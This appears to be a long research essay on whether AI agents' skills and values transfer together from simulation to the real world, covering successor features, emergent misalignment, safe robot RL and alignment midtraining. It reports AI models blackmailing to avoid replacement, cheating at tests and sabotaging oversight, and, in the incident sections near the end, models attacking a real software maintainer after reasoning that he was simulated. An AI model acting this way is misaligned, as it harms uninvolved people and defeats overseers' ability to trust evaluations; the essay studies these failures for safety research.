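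Byrnes doubts that context can ever be enough. In his thought experiment, developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that the model could not build on them. A human student's brain connections would gradually change until ideas such as "matrix" and "eigenvector" made sense, but the model's connections would stay fixed, so it would have to make sense of the whole subject again for each word it produced.

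One reader replied that a model can make later steps easier by writing itself explanations, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to do this well. The reader also doubted that automating AI research would require anything as new as linear algebra was to its inventors. Another reader pointed to Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, a method that almost instantly turns a document into a small update to a model's connections. Byrnes did not think it qualified as real continual learning.

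Byrnes's claim is difficult to test because, as he acknowledges, no ordinary task can show whether an AI worked something out on the fly or already knew how to do it. It seems fair to say that AI systems can now make major discoveries, especially where a computer can check the results, but still mostly depend on developers to build lasting knowledge into the next model.

A deployed language model with fixed connections is therefore closer to a helper whose desires are frozen than to one whose innate reward still changes them. It can add to its notes, but no reward changes its values between training runs. Its behaviour can show how well fixed values work in new situations, but it provides little evidence about how years of real smiles would change the values of a helper that still learns from reward.

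## Whether skills and values share representations and so transfer together

Byrnes's plan for freezing a brain-like agent's desires would attach the agent's goal to a concept it has already learned, such as human flourishing. The agent would also use that concept to predict what happens around it. Skills and values might therefore transfer together, because whatever keeps the concept accurate in the real world would also keep the goal as intended.

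Suppose the household helper's goal is to help people, and it learned what a person is in the simulated home. On its first day in the real flat, it mistakes a coat on a hook for a visitor and offers it tea. Its world model predicted that a visitor would answer, and the coat doesn't, so the helper learns to tell coats from people. It needed this correction for its skills, but the same correction also directs its help at the right things, without anyone having to correct its goal.

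### Concepts and sensory cues

The argument works better for goals tied to concepts than for goals tied to sensory cues. A smile detector fails if someone wears a surgical mask, but a helper with a concept of a happy person could judge by the person's voice, posture and appetite instead. The commenter who defended concepts on Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* would therefore rather specify an AI's goals in natural language, or pick them out from what it has learned, than instil them through reinforcement learning. But the commenter also expects an agent's stated goals to compete with those it absorbed in training, much as teenagers must reconcile their urges with the ideals they were taught.

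A concept can still fail in unfamiliar cases. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to training a network to recognise forks. A network trained only on forks with three to five tines may well get a two-tined fork wrong. An aligned AI similarly has to recognise humans, instructions and harm in settings unlike its training. In some unusual cases, it is also unclear where a concept's boundary should be. For example, an AI that wants to be helpful and harmless may notice that humans are only a tiny fraction of the beings it could help or harm.

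Prediction errors can correct the boundary of a concept only if that boundary affects what the agent expects to happen. If the helper confuses coats with visitors, it will make many wrong predictions. But suppose it could persuade a lonely grandfather to move into a care home when he at first didn't want to. It might correctly predict his health, his mood and how often his family would visit, and still not know whether persuading him counted as helping him. Sharing a concept between skills and goals therefore protects a goal from factual mistakes better than from mistakes about what matters.

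### A goal as a set of weights

A method from reinforcement learning makes the relationship between predictions and goals exact. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, showed how an agent could learn to represent a situation by the situations that tend to follow it. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea to features, which are measurable aspects of what happens at each step. If $\phi$ is the list of features and $w$ is a list of weights, the reward at each step is $\phi \cdot w$. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$ is

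$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_{t+1}\right] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be moved outside the sum. The remaining part, $\psi$, is the list of successor features, which predicts how much of each feature will follow, with later amounts counting for less. In this scheme, the agent's predictions are in $\psi$ and its goal is in $w$.

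Suppose the helper has two features, "person helped" and "battery used", with weights of 1 and −0.2. It can cook a full dinner (plan A) or heat up some soup (plan B). In the simulated home, dinner has successor features of (0.9, 1) and soup has (0.5, 0.5), so their scores are

$$0.9 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

The helper cooks dinner, but in the real flat it burns most of the food, so the true successor features for dinner fall to (0.3, 1), which scores only 0.1. Its skill has failed, but its goal hasn't changed. Once it has learned the new values of $\psi$, it will switch to soup, which still scores 0.4.

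Barreto and colleagues point out that an agent has to relearn only $\psi$ when the dynamics change and only $w$ when the rewards change. It can learn $\psi$ without any rewards, by checking its predictions against the features that actually follow:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right]$$

Learning $w$ requires someone or something to supply rewards, which matches the 2022 argument about corrective feedback.

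Experiments by Barreto and colleagues show how useful the separation can be. A simulated agent moved through four rooms, collecting objects whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing old policies. In another test, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 target positions also got better at reaching 8 others.

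These tests changed the rewards but kept the dynamics the same, whereas moving from simulation to reality changes the dynamics. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that the method assumes shared dynamics. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) relaxes that assumption by treating successor features from the old environment as noisy measurements of those in the new one. In the example, the helper would start with its simulated estimate for dinner and revise it as the burnt meals accumulated.

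The separation between predictions and goals is also incomplete, because $\psi$ depends on the policy. A helper that has always spent its evenings cooking may have accurate successor features for cooking but not for sitting and listening. If its designers changed $w$ to favour listening, it would have the new goal but would still have to learn how to achieve it.

If the features are right, a small mistake in the weights does limited damage. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how much an agent loses when it reuses policies that it learned for similar goals. The same reasoning applies to an agent that keeps acting on slightly wrong weights $w'$ when the intended ones are $w$. Its loss is at most

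$$\frac{2\,\phi_{\max}\,\lVert w - w' \rVert}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest possible length of the feature list. With $\phi_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and weights that are off by 0.02, the agent loses at most 0.4 out of a possible total of about 10. This is some comfort to designers who expect to get a goal slightly wrong, but it assumes that the agent's features measure the right things.

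Some neuroscientists have proposed that animals' brains make predictions like $\psi$, which help them take long-term rewards into account without planning every step. Barreto and colleagues describe an animal that values water more when it is thirsty and food more when it is hungry, which would correspond to a change in $w$. An animal that used such predictions could immediately value a familiar path to water more when it became thirsty, but it would have to revise its predictions if a fallen tree blocked the path.

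### When the shared feature is wrong

Now suppose that the helper's "person helped" feature also responds to posters of smiling faces, because the simulated home had no posters and its people smiled only when someone had helped them. Hanging posters around the real flat has successor features of (1.0, 0.1). Its score is

$$1.0 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.98$$

which beats both dinner and soup.

Better predictions make this mistake worse. The helper might at first expect posters to activate the feature only weakly, with successor features of (0.3, 0.1). Posters would then score 0.28, so it would make soup instead. Once it had seen a few posters and corrected this prediction, it would start putting up posters.

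Adjusting the weights can't fix the problem, because any positive weight on "person helped" rewards posters as much as people. The bound for slightly wrong weights doesn't help either. The designers need a feature that distinguishes posters from people, so it matters how the agent learns its features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* (2016), a network learned features that predicted the reward and contained enough information to reconstruct its input. Learning to reconstruct its input could push the helper to represent posters and people differently, but learning to predict the reward would not if the two had never earned different rewards in training.

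Experience might also teach the helper to distinguish a smiling face from a person it has helped, since a face on a poster never eats soup. But when one feature splits into two, the simulated rewards don't determine which one gets the old weight, because "smiling face" and "person helped" fit them equally well. The helper could end up with an excellent concept of help and still have smiling faces as its goal.

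Relearning a shared feature can even damage a goal that was right. Suppose the helper's feature originally tracked only help. In the real flat, smiles turn out to be useful for predicting what the family will do next, and further learning changes the feature into a blend of 60% help and 40% smiles. The weights stay at 1 and −0.2. Compare an evening of soup, which provides 0.5 of help and 0.2 of smiles for 0.5 of battery, with an evening of jokes, which provides no help and 1 of smiles for 0.1 of battery:

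| | Score with the old feature | Score with the blended feature |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Jokes | −0.02 | 0.38 |

The helper now prefers jokes, although nobody has rewarded it for them or changed its weights. Freezing $w$ would not prevent this. Designers would also have to either freeze the feature, which would stop the world model from improving it, or keep checking that the weights still applied to the same thing.

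### What insecure code did to a language model

Language models provide the best evidence that training can change values through representations the model also uses for other purposes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called "emergent misalignment".

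*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes control experiments in which misalignment did not appear when the model was trained on secure code, or on insecure code requested for educational purposes. A model can therefore learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious. The intention implied by the examples seems to have mattered more than the skill itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and looked for its cause. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, then tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

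OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every area tested, while training on correct answers did not. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

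Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a number, so it contains far less information than a written example. They concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. This fits the suggestion that a short pointer could align an AI once it has the right concept, although in this case the pointer selected a bad concept.

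### A villain the model already knew

To find that representation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as it processed some of its original training text, which produced 2.1 million features. They then picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most in the misaligned models and tested whether each one affected behaviour.

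The test, called steering, adds a multiple of a feature to the model's activity as it runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activity in a middle layer, $v$ is the feature's direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. A positive $\alpha$ made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and a negative $\alpha$ reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong features involved sarcasm or deliberately bad advice.

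The feature probably began as part of a skill, because representing villainy helps a model predict what villains say in text. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars then strengthened the feature because the feature made such advice more likely. The feature also covers many other kinds of villainous behaviour, so the model's behaviour changed in other areas too. In the terms used for the helper, the model went from knowing about a value to something closer to holding it.

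Later work supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning and uses random directions as a control. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

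Anthropic's persona selection model is a general theory of this kind. It compares a language model to an actor that learns many characters from text, and treats later training as selecting and refining one of them, the helpful assistant. Emergent misalignment may involve weakening this assistant character as well as strengthening a bad one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that become less active in misaligned models, and shows that reactivating some of them restores good behaviour.

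If one representation influences many kinds of behaviour, good traits should spread as well as bad ones. Wang and colleagues misaligned a model by training it on insecure code, then trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that training for good conduct in health conversations also improved behaviour in unrelated areas.

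The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had suppressed the broad character more thoroughly than the narrow habit of writing insecure code, so the two were at least partly separate.

### Where the sharing breaks down

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. Fine-tuning on insecure code reduced one measure of how stable the models' answers were by an average of 65%, while secure code did much less damage. On this account, a skill and a value deteriorate together. To separate them, the paper suggests repeating the harmful fine-tuning while also training the model to preserve how it answers questionnaires as other characters. If the assistant still turned malicious, that would show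 its values can change without the loss of that skill.

The evidence from reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, is also mixed. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat in training led to broader misalignment, including sabotaging safety research. Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect in models that learned to cheat at programming. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but none of their answers to the 44 standard prompts were misaligned, even though the toxic persona feature had become more active. According to a comment on Jan Betley's *RL creates split personas* (2026), Anthropic later trained Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of reward hacks, and the model became strongly reward-seeking but showed no emergent misalignment of the classic kind.

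In an essay without new experiments, Betley, who led the original study of insecure code, suggests that enough reinforcement learning ties a character to the context that rewards it. To see how this could happen, suppose a model's tendency to cheat in a given context is $g + c$, where $g$ applies everywhere and $c$ applies only in that context. Starting from 0, rewards for cheating on tasks with weak checks raise $g$ and $c_{\text{weak}}$ by 1 each. Honest training elsewhere then lowers $g$ and $c_{\text{honest}}$ by 1 each. This returns $g$ to 0, but the model's total tendency to cheat is still 1 where checks are weak, compared with −1 where it was trained to be honest.

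A model can seem repaired but still be misaligned on certain prompts. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes a model trained on a mixture of normal recipes and harmful seafood recipes. The model behaved well in general but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated conversation. When misaligned models were corrected with further training, the misalignment often returned if a prompt resembled the original harmful examples. The 120 examples of secure code may therefore have left some misalignment that standard test prompts miss, because those prompts don't look much like requests for insecure code.

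This is a particular concern for transfer because an agent could learn one set of values for situations like its training and another for everything else. It is unclear how much of this evidence applies to a brain-like agent, which would not learn characters by imitating text. Such an agent would still need to predict the people around it, so it could form representations of kindness and cruelty. But nobody has tested whether rewards would turn those representations into its own character, as they apparently did in o3-mini.

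Betley's account also covers beliefs, including the belief that a situation is simulated. In a 2026 security test, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Betley suggests that training could encourage this if it sometimes rewards attacks on real systems and never penalises them, because the model then earns no extra reward for concluding that its surroundings are real.

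A robot raised in a simulation could arrive in a real flat with the same belief. If the simulation had been accurate enough, both hypotheses would predict the same dropped cups and wet floors, so

$$\frac{P(\text{observations} \mid \text{simulated flat})}{P(\text{observations} \mid \text{real flat})} \approx 1$$

and experience would do almost nothing to correct it. This belief would be as hard to fix as a goal. It could also change how the robot's values applied, if the robot had learned that harm in a simulation doesn't count.

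## Measured conduct inside and outside the training setting, 2025 and 2026

Few researchers have measured both a skill and a goal in the same transfer from simulation to reality. The closest attempts are in robotics, where engineers have tested whether a robot that stayed within a safety limit in simulation still does so in the real world, and how much of its skill it retains.

### Safety limits on real robots

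Engineers can build a safety limit into training by scoring the robot twice. A reward measures how well it does its task, and a separate cost measures something they want to keep rare, such as collisions. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward $J(\pi)$ whose expected cost $C(\pi)$ stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

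Driving faster usually earns more reward and causes more collisions, so the best policy in the simulator tends to have a cost just under the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, and training produces a policy with a cost of 24 and a reward of 100. On the real robot, the cost rises by 20% to 28.8 and the reward falls by 10% to 90. The robot still does its task well but exceeds the limit. To stay within it, the policy would have needed a simulated cost of no more than $25/1.2 \approx 20.8$.

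A broken limit is weak evidence that safety transfers worse than skill, because only the limit has a pass mark. If the engineers had also required a reward of at least 95, the robot would have failed both tests.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested limits of this kind on a remote-controlled racing car and a four-legged robot. It first used ordinary domain randomisation, which keeps the average cost across many varied simulators within the limit. The average can meet the limit even when the cost in some simulators exceeds it. For example, a cost of 10 on half of the simulated floors and 40 on the other half averages 25, but the real floor may resemble the worse half. On both robots, policies trained this way met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality.

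The alternative that As and colleagues propose adds a safety margin where the simulator is least reliable. They prove that

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[D]$$

Here $D$ is the average distance between the robot's next state in the simulator and its next state in the real world, taken over the situations it meets in simulation. $L$ measures how sharply future costs can change between neighbouring states, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L = 1$ and $D = 0.5$, the last term is 4.5, so a simulated cost of 24 guarantees only that the real cost is at most 28.5.

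Nobody can calculate $D$ without data from the real robot, so As and colleagues run each step in several randomised simulators and measure how much the results differ. During training, they add this difference, multiplied by a constant, to the cost, so the robot learns to avoid movements with inconsistent results across the simulators. It may also avoid some movements that would have been safe.

Policies trained this way stayed within the limit in five real trials with the car and ten with the four-legged robot. On the four-legged robot, they lost about as much reward as the ordinary policies did when moved from simulation to reality. On the car, they did the task better, because the ordinary policies often overshot the target. So the ordinary policy for the four-legged robot transferred its skill fairly well but not its safety, while training differently in the same simulator transferred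 both.

These experiments measured two things before and after the same transfer, but a safety limit is only a proxy for a value. The robots broke their limits because their movements had consequences that the simulators had not predicted, which is a failure of skill. Nothing suggests that they were pursuing a goal their designers didn't intend. A robot can also stay within its limit and cause harm that the limit does not cover. For example, the household helper might never bump into a toddler but leave the scissors within the child's reach.

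Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, first published in 2025, covers this broader kind of danger. It gives models that could control robots a range of situations, some based on hospital injury reports, and tests whether they can recognise undesirable actions. It tests a model's judgement but not its conduct. It also doesn't follow a robot from a simulator into the real world, so it can't show whether good judgement transfers.

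### Explaining a value before giving examples

Language models provide more direct evidence about values, because developers train them to behave in particular ways and then test them in situations the training left out. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which value a model learns when its training examples fit more than one. They started from a model spec, a document that describes how developers want a model to behave. After the model had learned from general text, but before it learned from examples of good behaviour, they trained it on varied artificial documents about the spec and the reasons for it.

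In a small demonstration, researchers trained two copies of the language model Llama 3.1-8B on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other's to a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations that expressed these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

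The conversations about cheese were consistent with more than one goal, as was training in the simulated home, where helping people always made them smile. In games, fixing goal misgeneralisation required training levels where the two goals called for different behaviour. For the cheese conversations, the researchers resolved the ambiguity with an explanation, which could be far easier to produce than such levels if designers can't anticipate every situation in which two goals diverge.

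Li and colleagues then used scenarios from *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. In these scenarios, a model manages a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and has an opportunity to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company secrets. The models' training examples, by contrast, were single exchanges in ordinary conversations, with no tools and no hidden opportunity to discover.

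Training on the documents and then on the examples reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Examples that included written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Neither the documents nor the examples alone came close to the combined result. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same level of conduct. However, with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the documents.

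Another experiment compared three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added many more detailed rules. Both additions improved conduct. Explanations worked best against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. The result with explanations is encouraging for transfer, because no list of rules could cover everything a helper will find in a real flat.

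### Why a similar method failed at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a mostly negative result. Researchers made three versions of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. They trained the first on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behave well, the second on the same number about fictional AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning, mainly in mathematics and programming. The researchers gave them no safety training afterwards, to isolate the effect of the documents.

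The three versions scored about equally on difficult science questions and programming problems. On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the version trained on good AIs behaved best and the one trained on bad AIs behaved worst. In more varied conversations, those two mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, for example on programming problems they could pass only by cheating, the three had similar average scores. On some tests, the version trained on bad AIs behaved best. OpenAI suggests that reading about misconduct may have made it easier for the model to learn good behaviour later, but has no firm explanation.

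In this experiment, the effect on values faded as the tests became less like the training documents, while skill was the same in every version. This doesn't show that skill is more robust, because after the models had finished with the documents, they trained directly on mathematics and programming, and nothing reinforced the values during that time.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Li and colleagues also found that documents had a limited effect without later examples of good behaviour, and OpenAI's models had no such examples. The documents differed too. A story about a fictional AI telling the truth gives a model little reason to apply the lesson to itself, whereas a spec describes how that model should behave and why.

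The choice of tests may also explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues' spec covered how to respond to the prospect of being replaced, and their tests put models in that position. OpenAI tested many kinds of conduct. Two of its conversational tests clearly separated the good and bad versions, and one of these was a blackmail scenario adapted from the same Anthropic study, in which the version trained on good AIs behaved better. The amount of text is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens (short pieces of text), roughly eight times as many as Li and colleagues used when they measured the effect of adding more examples.

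### Rewarding good conduct directly

Jagadeesh and colleagues, another group at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to train the values themselves. They generated conversations that tested fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered twelve areas, including law, education and engineering, and each came with criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and the rest was standard. A comparison model received the same amount of training, all of it standard.

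The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests of conduct that other people had designed or that the company already used, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly worse on three. The researchers also tested the skills of the same two models:

| Test | Standard training | With 5% on good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 76.2% |
| Software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% |
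| Competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% |

The first two improvements were statistically significant. Evidently, developers don't always have to give up skill to improve conduct. But the table can't show whether skill or conduct generalises further, because the tests of skill were standard examinations, while most of the tests of conduct were deliberately unlike the training conversations.

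Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real conversations with users, so comparing them with the rest is the closest available comparison between real and staged settings. The model trained on good conduct did better on 14 of the 16, but its average gain across them was only 3.6 points. The average gain across all 53 tests was 9.1 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The improvement was about a third as large on the more realistic tests, but realism may not be the cause, because these tests also covered different behaviour and may have left less room for improvement.

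Two further experiments support the idea that the model learned something general. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded the model for general helpfulness, it did not significantly improve on any of ten representative tests. When they restricted the conversations to health, its score for not cheating on impossible programming problems rose from 13.6% to 40%, which is still low but a large gain from training on an unrelated subject. Greater caution explains a little of the overall result, since the model trained on all twelve areas refused 23.9% of requests in the tests of conduct, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. But among requests that neither model refused, it still did better than the comparison model on 19 of 20 tests.

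For an agent that keeps learning after it leaves the simulation, it also matters whether good values survive later training. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice. One had learned good conduct and the other had not yet had any reinforcement learning. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores on one health test fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35. On general questions about their goals and behaviour, the first model's score fell by only 0.07 and the second's by 0.46. The bad training spread much less beyond medicine in the model that had learned good conduct, but the researchers can't rule out that any long period of reinforcement learning would have made it similarly resistant.

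### Conduct towards people a model calls simulated

All of these results depend on models behaving in tests as they would elsewhere. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues found a reason to doubt this when they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its scenario was a test or real. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was a test. The scenario was fictional every time, so the comparison is between the model's stated beliefs, not between a test and a real setting. The researchers also didn't choose which belief the model adopted in each run, so whatever led it to suspect a test might have made it more careful for other reasons.

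That comparison suggested that tests could make models look safer than they are. The opposite problem appeared a year later, when models attacked real people while describing them as simulated.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could solve a security challenge. It had deliberately left internet access on and disabled some safety filters. On 28 July 2026, its staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to its model Claude Mythos 5, in 43 attempts. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious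 code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

Axios reported in August 2026 that the institute did not yet know to what extent the model had believed its situation was fictional (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this using a simulated copy of the incident. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

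With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be outside its task and would harm a real person. But even with all sixteen additions, it attacked in every observed run. It could therefore recognise the harm when asked, but this knowledge had little influence on what it did during the task. Five of the six other models showed a similar inconsistency, although for some the result depended on how the researchers phrased the question. Explicitly instructing Mythos 5 not to attack was far more effective than the additions, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

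The model's arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues counted fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable models from the same company, so poor reasoning ability does not explain them well. The researchers describe this as motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to finish the task.

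In September, Anthropic published an analysis of four other incidents, in which a faulty set-up had connected models to the real internet though testers had told them they had no access. One was the case where Mythos 5 published malicious software while insisting that everything around it was simulated. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same observations one at a time, without the task history, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model evidently could tell reality from simulation but did so badly when the answer would have stopped its work. In reruns, it gave up the attack only when the evidence that the system was real was unambiguous.

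Other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that it had no permission. An internal research model decided it was using a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped immediately. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

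These incidents resemble goal misgeneralisation, though this explanation is unproven. In a properly isolated exercise, a model can attack anything it can reach without harming anyone, so "solve the challenge" and "solve the challenge without harming anyone" require the same behaviour there, but not on the real internet. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some of its training runs but no increase as training went on, and it did not identify a single cause. Adding more training on good conduct reduced the problem.

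### What a low rate of misconduct can mean

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common this behaviour was. Each began after the model had failed to solve a security challenge by legitimate means. They measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and noted the reasons the models gave when they did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
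|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

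The two models that never attempted an attack may have had different reasons. Opus 5.5 mainly described attacking as wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mainly described it as impractical. A model that lacks the skill to attack can therefore look like one with good values, and the difference may appear only when a more capable model overcomes the obstacles.

The improvement in Anthropic's later models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The newer models may have better values, or they may be better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its attacks may be weaker evidence of how it would treat real people. The attacks still went beyond the task it was authorised to do.

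Anthropic had the same difficulty when it recreated its own incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Researchers can't safely repeat such an experiment on real people, so simulations will always leave some doubt about what a model would do if it knew its victims were real.

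The real incidents don't provide a clean comparison either. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 21% of its real runs at UK AISI and attempted an attack in 60% of the simulated scenarios, but the researchers designed those scenarios to provoke attacks. In Anthropic's case, the model's skills worked outside the exercise, since fifteen real systems installed the malicious software, but nobody had measured those skills and the model's restraint beforehand in a matching simulation.

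### From language models to agents raised in simulation

Some of this evidence applies quite directly to an agent that leaves a simulator. The models in these incidents had practised in artificial exercises and then, by design or by mistake, acted on the real world with their skills intact. A robot trained in a simulator where knocking people over went unpenalized could be just as careless with real people, whether or not it had trained on human text.

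But the models could explain away any sign of a real victim partly because they were familiar with security exercises, staged scenarios and simulated users. An agent from one of Cannell's low-technology worlds couldn't do this. It also couldn't behave well merely because it recognised a test, so its test results would be easier to trust than those of recent language models. It would lose that advantage when it left, because discovering that everyone it had grown up with was simulated would give it a much better reason than Mythos 5 had to suspect that the people in the next world were simulated too.

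The encouraging results may not carry over to a brain-like agent. Li and colleagues changed their models' behaviour by giving them documents to learn from, and those models acquire most of their behaviour from text. A brain-like agent that read the same documents would learn what its designers wanted, but on Byrnes's account its desires would still depend on its innate reward.

Unlike the models in these incidents, a brain-like agent would also have learned from the outcome. If its innate reward responded to other people's distress, it might have learned to stop, but only if it could perceive the distress, and it could not see or hear a software maintainer on the other side of the internet. It would be more likely to notice the satisfaction of completing its task, which might make it more willing to attack the next time.

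Researchers could test skills and goals together by training a fairly simple household robot in simulated homes. They would then give it the same choices, between helping people and making them smile, in a new simulated home and in a real flat. In both places, they would count how often it chose to help and how often it dropped a cup. They would then let it keep learning in the flat and repeat the count three months later to measure recovery.
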